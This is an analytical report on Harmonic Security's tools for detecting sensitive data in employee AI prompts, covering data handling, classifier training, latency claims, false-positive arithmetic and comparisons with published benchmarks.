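The records are fairly complete for Claude Enterprise. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* lists chats, uploaded files, and sessions in Cowork and the coding agent Claude Code, including the content of tool calls. For Claude Platform, which developers use to build software on Anthropic's models, the Compliance API supplies only events, such as the creation of a key or the download of a file, and not prompts or responses.

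Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes the session records as a beta feature. The records exclude Claude Code on the web and any sessions run through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A bank that uses Claude Code through Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, would get no transcripts of those sessions from the API.

Harmonic classifies the records after the conversation. It can tell the security team that someone uploaded a confidential contract, but by then the contract has already gone to Anthropic. The team can still contact the employee or tighten the policy. Anthropic lists dozens of companies that have built this kind of integration, including Cyberhaven, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare.

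According to Harmonic's newsletter, OpenAI's compliance logs for ChatGPT contain prompts and responses but not files, actions or tool calls. If an agent in ChatGPT sends a document to the wrong person, investigators need the logs of the email system or other service it used.

### Personal devices and unsupported apps

Harmonic's argument against bans, that employees will find a way around them, applies partly to its own software. The extension and endpoint agent keep working when a company laptop connects to a hotspot, but they do nothing on a home computer where they aren't installed.

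Harmonic therefore has no way to inspect a spreadsheet that an employee emails home and pastes into a personal ChatGPT account on a home computer. Yet the company's endpoint page lists "free-tier accounts on personal devices" among the things network products miss, just before explaining that Harmonic "sits on the device". Being on the device would help only if employees agreed to install their employer's monitoring software on their own computers.

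Unsupported apps are probably a smaller problem, at least in the browser. Harmonic offers prompt-level controls for only a fraction of the AI apps on the market, but a handful of tools account for nearly all the exposures it detects. Harmonic's data can't include prompts it couldn't read, however, so the data may understate the share of exposures that come from obscure tools.

The gap is more serious on the desktop, where even some of the best-known apps lack inline controls. A buyer would need to compare Harmonic's supported apps and operating systems with those its own staff use, because the total number of supported apps is a poor guide to whether Harmonic can block the important ones.

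### What does the Cisco listing amount to?

Harmonic's funding announcement also mentions Agent Builder, a product from the networking company Cisco. Harmonic says it is "named among the ecosystem integrations" and connects through MCP. This is a much smaller development than the MCP Gateway, and there is no sign that Cisco has chosen Harmonic to police its customers' agents.

Cisco's Agent Builder, announced on 2 June 2026, lets IT departments create agents for jobs such as checking network settings or investigating faults. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that these agents could connect to more than 40 outside platforms, while Cisco wrote of more than 50 planned integrations. Cisco's post mentions Harmonic only in a closing list of more than 50 companies it thanks, including Microsoft, Okta and Slack. Cisco added that some of the features may still be in development and that it will offer them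 "on a when-and-if available basis".

Cisco uses its own product, AI Defense, to enforce policy in Agent Builder. Cisco says AI Defense scans outside integrations before customers use them and inspects every agent's work in real time. Harmonic sells something similar for other agents, so Cisco is both its partner and its competitor on this platform.

Harmonic probably supplies information. Once a customer connects a product to Agent Builder, authorised agents can use that product's data and actions. An agent investigating a leak might look up Harmonic's recent alerts. The listing could help Harmonic reach Cisco's customers, but neither company has said how many use the connection.

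### Where does the employees' data go?

To inspect prompts, Harmonic has to handle the same confidential material its customers want to keep from outside companies. Its marketing suggests that the inspection happens on the employee's computer. The healthcare page says its models "run locally", and *The business wants Claude* refers to "on-device language models".

Under Harmonic Security's subscription agreement, the company hosts and operates its main product, which is "cloud-based". The browser extension, endpoint agent and gateway "collect, read and process" employees' interactions with other applications. Harmonic Security's *Data Protection Agreement* also describes a software-as-a-service product that collects information about web browsing and exchanges with outside applications.

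According to Harmonic Security's list of subcontractors, Amazon Web Services hosts the service's application and ClickHouse provides its database, in either the European Union or the United States. Customers can ask for hosting in the EU.

The two accounts are compatible if the models classify a prompt on the laptop and the software then sends the result to Harmonic's cloud, where the security team can see it. But the contract also allows Harmonic to receive the prompt itself. Under its terms, everything the extension, endpoint agent and gateway collect counts as customer content, which Harmonic may use to provide and improve the service. Records from the Compliance API must take a different route because they come from Anthropic's servers, not the employee's computer.

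If the detector works, flagged prompts are the most sensitive ones, so a central collection of their full text would be valuable to an attacker. A law firm or bank would want to know whether Harmonic keeps the whole prompt, a short extract or only a label such as "merger material", and whether that differs between the browser extension and the other points of inspection.

In its contract, Harmonic promises not to train AI models on the content, and to share prompts only with approved subcontractors unless the customer consents. Customers have 30 days after the contract ends to export their data. Harmonic must then return or delete any personal data as the customer instructs, though backup copies may remain until their scheduled deletion.

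From 17 December 2026, Harmonic Security plans to use an outside company, Pylon Labs, to manage support requests. Pylon will not receive data from the platform itself, but it will receive whatever customers put in their messages, including any screenshot of a flagged prompt.

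## How does a small language model decide that a prompt is sensitive?

Many of Harmonic's detectors give each prompt a score between 0 and 1 for one kind of sensitive data, such as merger plans. If the score passes a threshold, the software treats the prompt as sensitive and applies the employer's policy. Harmonic's engineers train a model to tell sensitive examples from harmless ones using labelled data, rather than writing rules for what a merger memo looks like.

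The most detailed public account of this work describes a 2025 project with Amazon Web Services (AWS). Employees of Harmonic and AWS wrote it, and AWS sells the computing services the project used, so neither company had much reason to dwell on failures, though they do report one.

### What text rules miss

Suppose an analyst types, "We can go to 40 a share if their board drops the break fee, but nobody outside the team can know before Thursday." A rule that searches for "merger" or "acquisition" would miss this message because it contains neither word. Adding "merge" and "acquire" to the rule wouldn't catch it either, and would flag programmers who merge code and marketing staff who acquire customers.

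Rules can miss even a password if someone writes it in a sentence. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025), a study of sensitive information left in the source files of scientific papers, gives the example of a comment that names a user and says the corresponding credential is "Leaky5678". Rules can also flag harmless text. Park, Kim and Shim point out in *PolicyGuard* (2026) that a string in the format of an access key may be a working key or a placeholder from a manual, and only the surrounding text shows which.

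Some systems combine pattern matching with language models. *SafeGPT* (2026) proposes a design that first uses patterns to find structured secrets, then uses a language model to find things like customer names, and finally compares the prompt with the company's internal documents. The last step could catch a project's code name, which a model that has never seen the company's files wouldn't recognize. Harmonic's pre-trained models would have the same difficulty unless the rest of the prompt revealed the subject.

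### Why not ask a large model?

A general-purpose model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o could probably tell that the analyst's message is about a takeover. Paterson concedes this in Harmonic Security's *Harmonic Origins and the Failures of Legacy Data Protection* (2025), but calls checking everything this way "expensive and slow". He claims that Harmonic's own models are 300 times faster than ChatGPT and 90% more accurate, but doesn't describe a test. The post is dated April 2025, but he probably wrote it in mid-2024, because it describes a commercial launch as less than a week away.

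The cost argument is strongest for large volumes of long documents. *Lean and Mean*, from the cloud security company Wiz, estimates that a large model costs $0.005 to $0.10 per file, and Wiz scans millions of code files a day. At two to three seconds per file, checking 5 million files one after another would take up to 174 days.

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared large models with small classifiers on four standard datasets. Classifying film reviews cost $843 per million requests with GPT-4o and $12 with the cheapest small model. At those rates, checking all 22.5 million prompts and files in Harmonic's 2025 study would have cost about $19,000 with GPT-4o and $280 with the small model. Adding a policy of 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words) to every request, the length that Park and colleagues used, would raise the GPT-4o bill to roughly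 $86,000. Longer files would cost more, but Harmonic could afford this bill after raising $50 million.

Speed matters more, because the employee has to wait for the result. On three of the datasets, GPT-4o's median response time was between 326 and 411 milliseconds, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was between 1.0 and 1.4 seconds. The small models took 98 to 197 milliseconds on short phrases and news items, but one of them took 622 milliseconds on the longer film reviews, slower than GPT-4o. Valdes Gonzalez ran the small models on ordinary processors without a graphics chip (GPU), so a small model still needs suitable hardware to be fast.

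The third objection is privacy. If the large model belongs to an outside company, the employer has to send that company the prompt to find out whether the prompt is safe to send. Wiz reports that its customers explicitly refuse to share their code this way. A payments company described in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) avoids the problem by running its detectors inside its own systems, before any prompt goes to an AI provider.

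Large models have the advantage of being able to follow new instructions immediately. Park and colleagues gave theirs a 106-line policy in plain language and improved it with about 15 minutes of editing. A small classifier can detect only the categories in its training data, so if a customer wants to protect unreleased product plans, somebody has to collect examples and train a new detector. According to N47's *Data protection in the age of AI*, Harmonic's customers can define policies in natural language. Because a fixed classifier cannot learn a new category from a written description, such policies must either combine existing detectors or use a more general model.

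### From text to a probability

The models in the AWS project are encoders, a type of language model that turns text into numbers instead of writing a reply. An encoder splits the prompt into tokens and represents each one as a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model then adjusts every token's list based on the tokens before and after it, so "share" gets different numbers in "40 a share" and "share the file".

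A small final component, called a classification head, takes a list of numbers that represents the whole text. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score, z. The standard formula for turning that score into a probability is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88, and a score of −2 gives 0.12.

A chatbot produces its answer one token at a time, while an encoder needs only one pass through the text. This saves little time when the answer is a single word. In Valdes Gonzalez's test on film reviews, GPT-4o took a median of 345 milliseconds, of which about 342 passed before its first token arrived. Most of the encoder's speed advantage therefore has to come from its size and from where it runs.

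Harmonic and AWS chose ModernBERT, an updated version of Google's BERT encoder. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced it in two sizes, with 149 million and 395 million parameters. The model was trained on 2 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific writing, with 30% of the tokens hidden for it to predict. It learned a good deal about how language works this way before it was trained to recognise sensitive topics such as mergers.

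ModernBERT can process 8,192 tokens at once, enough for several pages of a contract, compared with 512 for the original BERT. To keep this fast, only every third layer relates each token to the whole text, while the other layers relate it only to tokens within a 128-token window. On one high-end consumer graphics card, the smaller version processed about 148,000 tokens a second in short texts and 124,000 in the longest ones.

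Warner and colleagues trained ModernBERT mostly on English and warn that it can't be applied directly to other languages. This could be a serious limitation for Harmonic because its customers' employees also put contracts and merger documents into translation tools. A detector that works well on an English takeover memo might fail to flag the German original. The account of the AWS project does not mention tests in other languages.

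A classifier of this kind also gives only one result for the whole text. It can label a three-page memo as probably about a merger, but it doesn't identify which sentence led to that result. Other encoders label individual words. AWS's *OpenAI privacy-filter for PII detection and masking is now available* (2026) describes one that marks names, addresses and account numbers so that a program can mask them. Harmonic promises to show employees exactly what it flagged, so for merger content it would have to check a prompt in smaller passages or add another method.

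### What happens at the threshold?

The detector flags a prompt as sensitive when the probability it assigns is above a threshold that someone has set. Suppose a test set contains 100 prompts about mergers, along with many harmless ones. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags 120 prompts, of which 90 concern mergers. Its precision, the share of flagged prompts that are sensitive, is 75%. Its recall, the share of sensitive prompts that it flags, is 90%.

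Raising the threshold to 0.8 might cut the number of flagged prompts to 75, of which 70 are correct. Precision rises to 93% and recall falls to 70%. Employees see far fewer mistaken warnings, but 30 merger prompts get through instead of 10.

Engineers often combine the two measures into an F1 score, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is 0.82 at the lower threshold and 0.80 at the higher one. A bank worried about leaks and a software company worried about annoying its developers would choose different thresholds, even though the scores are nearly equal. A customer therefore can't tell from an improvement in F1 alone whether the detector now misses fewer sensitive prompts or interrupts employees less often.

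### Training on documents that other models wrote

Harmonic previously used a model with 8 billion parameters, which is large for a small language model. In *How Harmonic Security improved their data-leakage detection system with low-latency fine-tuned models*, a December 2025 post written with AWS staff, Woolgar-O’Neil, Cockrill and Cunliffe describe it as accurate but slow, with a delay of one to two seconds. They wanted a faster replacement that was at least as accurate, could handle more traffic and could stay in European data centres for customers who required it.

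The team began with mergers and acquisitions. The new model had to answer one yes-or-no question about each text. This made it easy to add to Harmonic's existing system, which runs several such classifiers on a prompt at the same time. The team also considered Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 2 2B, two small models that generate text, but found ModernBERT faster and more accurate.

Real merger documents are hard to obtain because companies keep them secret, so the team used two large models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro, to write artificial ones. It grouped Harmonic's existing examples by meaning and drew from different groups to give the models a varied set to imitate. The instructions included information about the subject, and a randomness setting kept the results from becoming too uniform. Nova Pro and a Llama model then checked the new texts for relevance and quality.

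The large models wrote three kinds of text for the merger detector:

| Kind of example | Content | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Explicit merger information, with terms such as "acquisition" and "synergy estimates" | Sensitive |
| Negative | Ordinary business writing with no features of a merger | Harmless |
| Near miss | Similar business deals that are not mergers, such as joint ventures | Harmless |

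The near misses are meant to improve precision. If every harmless example were about office parties or database errors, the model could score well by flagging anything that mentioned a deal. A near miss, such as a memo about a joint venture, uses much of the same vocabulary as a sensitive example, so the model has to learn a finer distinction.

Artificial texts increased the number of training examples for the merger detector about tenfold. Because the large models run only during training, they don't add cost or delay each time an employee sends a prompt. Wiz similarly used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to label code for its own small model.

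The choice of positive examples is less reassuring. A model trained on documents full of words like "merger" and "deal terms" may learn to depend on those words, which is the main weakness of a text rule. Near misses teach the model that deal vocabulary can be harmless, but not that a message without such vocabulary, like the analyst's line about 40 a share, can be sensitive. Harmonic's original examples may include such messages, but Woolgar-O’Neil and colleagues give no results for them.

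They also don't describe the test data. They say they added the artificial texts to the merger dataset and kept the same mix of labels in the training and evaluation sets. This suggests that some artificial texts were in the evaluation set too. If so, the reported accuracy partly measures how well ModernBERT recognises the writing of Llama and Nova Pro.

### How the model learns from its errors

During training, the model gives each example a probability, and a formula called a loss function measures how wrong it was. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the loss smaller. The merger detector used binary cross-entropy:

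Loss = −[y ln(p) + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the model's probability that the text is sensitive, and y is 1 if it really is and 0 if it isn't. For a genuine merger memo, only the first term counts, so the loss is −ln(p). If the model gives the memo a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.105. If it gives 0.1, the loss is 2.303, about 22 times as much. Confident mistakes therefore have a large effect on the model.

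Easy examples can still dominate the total loss because there are so many of them. A thousand texts that the model already gets right with 0.9 confidence add up to a loss of 105, compared with 2.3 for one bad mistake. Training may then mostly make the model slightly more confident about cases it already handles well.

For a second model, which had to recognise several kinds of data, the team used focal loss. Researchers at Facebook developed it for finding objects in photographs, where a program may examine 100,000 locations and find something in only a few. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, define it as:

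Focal loss = −(1 − q)^γ × ln(q)

In this formula, q is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, whether that answer is "sensitive" or "harmless". The number γ (gamma) controls how strongly the formula reduces the loss on easy examples. With γ = 2, the formula multiplies the loss at q = 0.9 by 0.01, reducing it from 0.105 to 0.001. At q = 0.1, it multiplies the loss by 0.81, reducing it only from 2.303 to 1.865. The thousand easy texts now have a total loss of about 1.05, less than the 1.865 from the single bad mistake.

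Lin and colleagues found that γ = 2 worked best for photographs. Harmonic and AWS tried values from 1 to 3, since the best value for business documents could differ.

### Searching for the best settings

The value of γ is a hyperparameter, a setting that engineers choose and the model does not learn. Other hyperparameters include the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each training step, and dropout, the share of the model's internal connections that training switches off at random to stop the model from memorising examples.

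The team searched for good combinations of settings with Optuna, a free program that Akiba, Sano and colleagues introduced in *Optuna* (2019). Its default method starts with random settings. *Fractal interpolation in the context of prediction accuracy optimization* (2024) explains that the method then divides past trials into a better and a worse group and estimates how the settings are distributed in each. For new trials, it favours values that are common in the better group and rare in the worse one. Optuna can also stop an unpromising trial early to save computing time.

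Trial 42 produced the highest F1 score for the merger detector. Dropout accounted for 48% of the variation in F1 between trials, and the learning rate for another 21%. The team thought dropout's importance explained why earlier versions had quickly overfitted, learning the training examples too closely and doing worse on new ones. Artificial data can make overfitting more likely, because texts that two models wrote from similar instructions tend to resemble each other.

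### Did the smaller model do better?

ModernBERT's 149-million-parameter version was about four times as fast as the old model on merger content:

| Time to classify a text | Old 8-billion-parameter model | ModernBERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 189 ms | 46 ms |
| 95th percentile | 260 ms | 81 ms |
| 99th percentile | 287 ms | 102 ms |
| Slowest | 346 ms | 183 ms |

Accuracy rose by 1.56% and F1 by 2.26%. The smaller model, with a fiftieth of the parameters, may have done slightly better because it had only one narrow task and ten times as many examples to learn from. Valdes Gonzalez similarly found that trained encoders beat GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at sorting news by topic, though the large models were slightly better on film reviews.

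Woolgar-O'Neil and colleagues don't give either model's accuracy, so these percentages show only the direction of the change. A rise of 1.56% could take a detector from 80% to 81.2% or from 97% to 98.5%. They also don't give the new detector's precision or recall.

One server running the new model could also classify more texts, up to 1,185 a minute with a delay below a second, which is 48% more than the old model's 800. The post gives a range of 48% to 640%, but the upper figure compares the total for five ModernBERT servers with the same 800. Capacity was probably not an urgent problem. The prompts and files in Harmonic's 2025 study averaged about 43 a minute over the year, although working hours would have been much busier.

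These servers were in AWS's data centres, so a prompt had to leave the employee's computer before the merger detector could read it. That conflicts with Harmonic's marketing about models that "run locally". Harmonic may have moved its detectors onto laptops since then, or may use different detectors on laptops. A model of this size can run without a graphics chip, as Valdes Gonzalez's tests show, but it would probably take longer than 46 milliseconds on a long prompt.

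### Latency figures that do not fit

Woolgar-O'Neil and colleagues write that the old system took 1–2 seconds, but in their table the old model took at most 346 milliseconds on merger content. In their conclusion, they describe the improvement as a drop from 1–2 seconds to under 500 milliseconds, a "76% reduction at median", but the 76% comes from the fall from 189 to 46 milliseconds.

The longer delay may include steps outside the model, such as sending the prompt over the internet, waiting for a free server and combining the results of several detectors. In that case, changing the model would not have solved the problem, because saving 143 milliseconds would only reduce a one-second delay to about 860 milliseconds, still well above the target. Either the team also improved other parts of the system, or it measured the old model under much lighter traffic than in normal use.

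The target also changes within the post. At the start, the goal is a delay below 500 milliseconds for 95% of requests. In the section on load testing, it is an average below 500 milliseconds, with 95% of requests finishing within about one second. The second target is looser because it allows those 95% of requests to take up to about twice as long.

Harmonic Security now advertises "under 200 milliseconds" for every analysis and claims 96% greater accuracy than pattern matching. The merger detector's times are consistent with the speed claim if they cover the whole wait, but the post doesn't say whether they include the trip to the server and back. Running many detectors at once also adds some delay, because the software has to wait for the slowest. If ten independent detectors each exceed their own 95th-percentile time on 5% of prompts, about 40% of prompts will have at least one slow result.

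### One model for several kinds of data

Running a separate classifier for each kind of data means processing the same prompt many times, so Harmonic and AWS also trained the larger ModernBERT to recognise four categories in a single pass. It produces a probability for each category, and each has its own threshold, so a spreadsheet can count as both a sales pipeline and a financial projection. The team tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.8.

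| Kind of data | Old model, median | Combined model, median | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and payment | 198 ms | 158 ms | Large fall |
| Sales pipeline | 194 ms | 162 ms | Large fall |
| Financial projections | 384 ms | 160 ms | Gain |
| Investment portfolio | 397 ms | 160 ms | Gain |

The combined model was faster in every category but less accurate in two, and the post gives no figures for the gains or losses. The categories may have been too similar for one model to separate well. An invoice and a sales forecast can both consist of customer names, products and amounts, and differ mainly in whether the sale has already happened.

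Harmonic kept separate classifiers for its first version. Four copies of the smaller ModernBERT total only about 600 million parameters, compared with 395 million for the combined model, and they can run at the same time. A combined model would save much more with 30 categories than with four, so Harmonic has a reason to return to the idea as it adds categories.

In their conclusion, Woolgar-O'Neil and colleagues nevertheless list "maintained precision across categories" as an achievement. That may be true of the detectors Harmonic actually used, but it describes the experiment poorly, because accuracy fell sharply in half the categories.

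### Letting a coding agent tune a detector

Harmonic Security's *Engineering at Harmonic* (April 2026) described a different way to improve a detector. Customers had asked for better precision in one component that finds personal information. A Harmonic engineer built autotune, a tool that runs on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and gave it 30 trials to improve the component. The idea came from autoresearch, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's project in which an agent plans and runs its own experiments.

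Optuna can only choose values for settings that engineers have listed, while Autotune can also change the detector's code. It reads the existing program, proposes a change, tests it and uses the result to guide the next change. Over the 30 trials, it added steps to simplify and rescale the data, created new features for the detector and adjusted the thresholds. The features and rescaling suggest that the detector is more than a language model that reads text and returns a probability.

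F1 rose by 20%, mostly because of better precision. For example, if recall stayed at 80%, raising precision from 60% to 85% would produce a gain of that size. The share of alerts that are mistaken would fall from 40% to 15%, which employees would notice.

F1 cannot exceed 1, so the detector's score must have been 0.83 or lower before it rose by 20%. At 0.83, with equal precision and recall, one in six alerts would have been wrong, and the detector would have missed one in six sensitive items. The engineer had nevertheless thought that the detector was performing well and had little room for improvement.

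An agent that tries 30 versions against the same test data may pick one that scored well partly by luck. Harmonic Security says the improvement held up under proper validation, but doesn't describe the validation or give the scores before and after. It acknowledges that engineers still have to check unusual cases and measure whether each change slows the detector down. It reports no timings for the new version.

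## How accurate is this kind of detection?

Harmonic advertises "96% greater accuracy" than pattern matching but gives no test results to support the figure. In other researchers' tests, models trained to find sensitive data did much better than text rules, and often better than larger general-purpose models. Even a detector with excellent test scores could be wrong in about half of its warnings at work, because most of what employees send is harmless.

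### What does "96% greater accuracy" mean?

The figure appears twice on Harmonic Security's product page *Prevent sensitive data leaks into AI tools*, first in a comparison with "legacy DLP" and then in one with regular expressions, although many DLP products combine these with other methods. Harmonic doesn't name the rival product, describe the test data or define accuracy.

Accuracy normally means the share of all items, sensitive and harmless, that a detector classifies correctly. It can't exceed 100%, so one method can be 96% more accurate than another only if the other is right at most 51% of the time. Accuracy that low is hard to believe for ordinary traffic, because if 2.6% of prompts are sensitive, software that never flags anything is right 97.4% of the time.

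Harmonic may have used a test set with equal numbers of sensitive and harmless texts. Rules that missed almost every sensitive text would then score about 50%, and a good model could score 98%. Or the company may mean something else by accuracy, such as the number of sensitive items found.

The figure could also have come from a comparison of alert numbers. Harmonic engaged the analyst firm Enterprise Strategy Group (ESG) to review its product in 2024. One customer told ESG that Harmonic had raised "96% fewer alerts" over a month than the customer's existing DLP tools, according to Harmonic Security's *Tried and Tested* (2025). Harmonic Security's press release on the review, *Harmonic Protect Saves 75% of Time and Cost*, presents this as a general result and doesn't mention that it came from a single customer. Harmonic has not linked the alert figure to the accuracy claim, and the match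 may be a coincidence. The same release also gives 96% as the share of surveyed organisations that had rules for generative AI or were developing them.

Fewer alerts would not prove greater accuracy, since a tool that detects nothing also raises no alerts. The older tools may also have monitored email and other traffic that Harmonic didn't check. The customer did describe one success, in which Harmonic stopped loan information that the customer believed no text rule would have caught. In a separate note, ESG credits Harmonic's small models with "precision as well as low latency", but gives no measurements of either.

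### Why rare data leads to false alarms

Suppose employees send 100,000 prompts, of which 2.6% are sensitive, the rate Harmonic reported for 2025. A detector with 95% recall flags 2,470 of the 2,600 sensitive prompts. If its false positive rate is 2%, it also flags 1,948 of the 97,400 harmless ones, so 56% of its 4,418 flags are correct. If the false positive rate is 0.2%, it flags 195 harmless prompts, and 93% of its flags are correct.

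The problem is worse for a detector that looks for only one kind of data. Merger material made up 12.6% of Harmonic's exposures, or about 328 in 100,000 prompts:

| What the detector looks for | False positive rate | Correct flags | Mistaken flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any sensitive data | 2% | 2,470 | 1,948 | 56% |
| Any sensitive data | 0.2% | 2,470 | 195 | 93% |
| Merger material | 2% | 312 | 1,993 | 14% |
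| Merger material | 0.2% | 312 | 199 | 61% |

Harmonic's 2.6% is the share of prompts its software flagged, so some of those flags are probably mistakes, but the figure alone doesn't show how many. A detector with 95% recall and a 2% false positive rate would flag 2.6% of prompts even if only 0.65% were sensitive, and about three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. If the false positive rate were 0.2% instead, the same share of flags would mean that about 2.5% of prompts were sensitive, and fewer than one flag in ten would be wrong.

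An overall score can fail to show this difference. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested how well language models detect insider threats, meaning harmful behaviour by an organisation's own staff. DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both had an F1 score of 0.80. But DeepSeek flagged three people, with a false positive rate of 2.1%, while Llama flagged 41, with a false positive rate of 81.3%. A security team could investigate three people, but investigating 41 would be close to reviewing everyone.

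### What happens with 25 detectors?

Harmonic has more than 25 small language models, according to its profile on the software review site G2. If an employer turns on 25 detectors and any one of them can trigger a warning, it will get more false warnings than it would from a single detector. Suppose each has a false positive rate of 0.2% and their errors are independent. The chance that none of them flags a harmless prompt is 0.998^25, or 95.1%. The other 4.9% of harmless prompts would receive at least one mistaken flag.

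At that rate, the detectors would flag about 4,755 harmless prompts in the example with 100,000 prompts. If together they still find 95% of the sensitive ones, only 34% of flagged prompts would be sensitive. An employee who sends 200 harmless prompts a month would get about ten mistaken flags a month, compared with one every two or three months at a combined false-positive rate of 0.2%.

The detectors' errors are probably not fully independent. A memo about a joint venture might wrongly trigger both the merger detector and the one for financial projections, but only one prompt would be interrupted. If all 25 detectors made mistakes on exactly the same prompts, the combined rate would stay at 0.2%.

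Harmonic's combined rate also appears to be below 4.9%, because its software found 2.6 exposures per 100 prompts and files in 2025, including any mistaken ones. This assumes that Harmonic did not remove doubtful flags before publishing the total. If errors are independent, each of the 25 detectors could make only one mistake in about 12,500 harmless prompts to keep the combined rate at 0.2%. An employer can also turn off detectors it doesn't need or raise their thresholds.

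### Tests on workplace queries

The test that most resembles Harmonic's task comes from researchers at Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian IT company. In *QueryShield*, Ramrakhiyani, Myalil and colleagues (2025) collected 1,500 queries that employees might send to an outside chatbot. Staff wrote some based on their own work and ChatGPT produced similar ones, for a total of 600. ChatGPT wrote another 300 about specified types of sensitive data, and the remaining 600 came from a public dataset.

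Two people checked each query, and the team classed 464 as sensitive. It then rewrote them without the sensitive details and added the new versions as harmless examples. A model therefore had to learn what made a query sensitive, not just what subject it was about.

| Model | How the team prepared it | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | Trained on the queries | 90.2% | 94.6% |
| Attn-BERT | Trained on the queries | 87.3% | 97.6% |
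| Mistral 7B | Trained on the queries | 85.6% | 97.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Gave it eight examples with each query | 59.9% | 75.2% |
| Mistral 7B | Gave it eight examples with each query | 50.9% | 59.7% |

Training made a bigger difference than size. Mistral went from the worst result to nearly the best, and T5-base, a much smaller model, had the highest precision. This supports Harmonic's decision to train its own models. But GPT-4o-mini was a cheap model even in 2024, so the comparison doesn't show how the best large models would do.

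About 22% of the test queries were sensitive, a far higher share than in Harmonic's data. T5-base's results imply a false positive rate of about 3%. With the same error rates, its precision would fall from 90% to about 46% if only 2.6% of queries were sensitive.

Real prompts may also be harder to classify. Many of the harmless queries in the public dataset, such as a request to build a simple web server, had nothing to do with a particular company. The labels reflect a strict view of what is sensitive. One query asked about trends in employee benefits and mentioned that the company offered health insurance, retirement savings and help with tuition fees. The annotators labeled it sensitive, but many employers would include the same list in a job advertisement.

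SANS, an American organisation that trains security professionals, published *Your Sensitive Data Has Left the Chat* (Davis, 2026). Davis tests whether both large and small language models can classify sensitive data well, and proposes a way for companies to check what staff upload to chatbots. Davis argues in the abstract that most commercial data loss prevention (DLP) detection still depends on regular expressions or keywords, even in products that use machine learning. The abstract doesn't report how well the models scored.

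### Tests on documents

A larger comparison, *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026), used documents instead of prompts. Its detector, TorchSight, is free and based on Qwen 3.5, a model with 27 billion parameters. Dobrovolskyi trained it on about 78,000 examples, more than half of them written by GPT-4.

The main test used 1,000 artificial documents, of which 600 contained sensitive data, 150 contained attacks such as phishing messages, and 250 were safe. Each system had to sort the documents into seven categories. Dobrovolskyi also tested several of the systems on 500 public documents.

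| System | Right category, artificial documents | Safe documents wrongly flagged | Right category, public documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TorchSight | 95.0% | 2.0% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B without the extra training | 86.3% | Not given | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.9% | 33.2% | 86.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79.9% | 22.4% | Not given |
| GPT-5 | 76.9% | 48.8% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.4% | 63.2% | 82.0% |
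| 48 text rules | 52.7% | 12.8% | Not given |

The text rules recognised 84% of the documents containing credentials but none of the medical or confidential ones. This fits Harmonic's argument that patterns miss sensitive prose. But the rules wrongly flagged fewer safe documents than any of the commercial models, so a model that can read context doesn't necessarily raise fewer false alarms than pattern matching. Dobrovolskyi gave all the models the same instructions, which were part of TorchSight's training. The commercial models, all from 2025, might have raised fewer false alarms with instructions written for them.

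TorchSight's results by category imply that it flagged all 600 documents with sensitive data, though it sometimes chose the wrong category. The seven documents it wrongly passed as safe all contained attacks. If only 2.6% of documents were sensitive, a 2.0% false positive rate would make 43% of its flags wrong, even if it caught every sensitive one. The 2.0% comes from five mistakes in 250 documents, so the true rate on similar documents could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9% to 4.6%.

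Dobrovolskyi developed TorchSight and created the artificial documents used to train and test it, which may have helped TorchSight in the main test. Its lead was smaller on the public documents. These included 80 emails from the energy company Enron, which are probably the closest material in the study to ordinary office writing. Claude Sonnet 4 classified 70 of the emails correctly, and TorchSight classified 67 correctly.

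Some of the apparent errors were mistakes in the official labels. Two reviewers checked 200 documents from the two sets. TorchSight had disagreed with the official label on 25 of them, and the reviewers decided the label was wrong in 15 of those cases. A difference of a few percentage points between detectors may therefore mean little.

TorchSight also takes 4.4 seconds per document, which is far too slow for checking prompts as employees send them. Its results show that specialised training helps, but it has about 180 times as many parameters as Harmonic's merger detector, so they don't show how well a model that small can do.

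*You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* tested language models on 300 artificial comments like those in the source files of papers. Many found at least one sensitive item in a comment but struggled to find them all. Finding one item may be enough to block a prompt, but not to remove every sensitive detail from it.

Artificial test data can also favour the wrong detector. *Detection of Personal Data in Structured Datasets Using a Large Language Model* (2025) compared tools that look for personal data in tables. One of them, CASSED, was nearly perfect on an artificial dataset but often missed personal data in public datasets from Kaggle and OpenML. A detector based on GPT-4o did worse than CASSED on the artificial dataset but missed less in the public ones.

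### Facts outside the prompt

A detector that analyzes only the text will inevitably make some mistakes. Suppose a finance manager pastes a paragraph about quarterly revenue into a chatbot. The paragraph is highly confidential the day before the company announces its results, but by the day after, anyone can read the same figures on the company's website. The detector must give the same answer on both days, so it will be wrong on one of them.

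To solve this, the software would need other information, such as a calendar of announcements or a list of current deals, rather than more training. *ACCESS DENIED INC* (2025) describes a related problem with AI assistants that search company files, where the same fact may be open to one employee and off limits to another. Filtering out whole documents doesn't work well, because many contain both sensitive and ordinary information.

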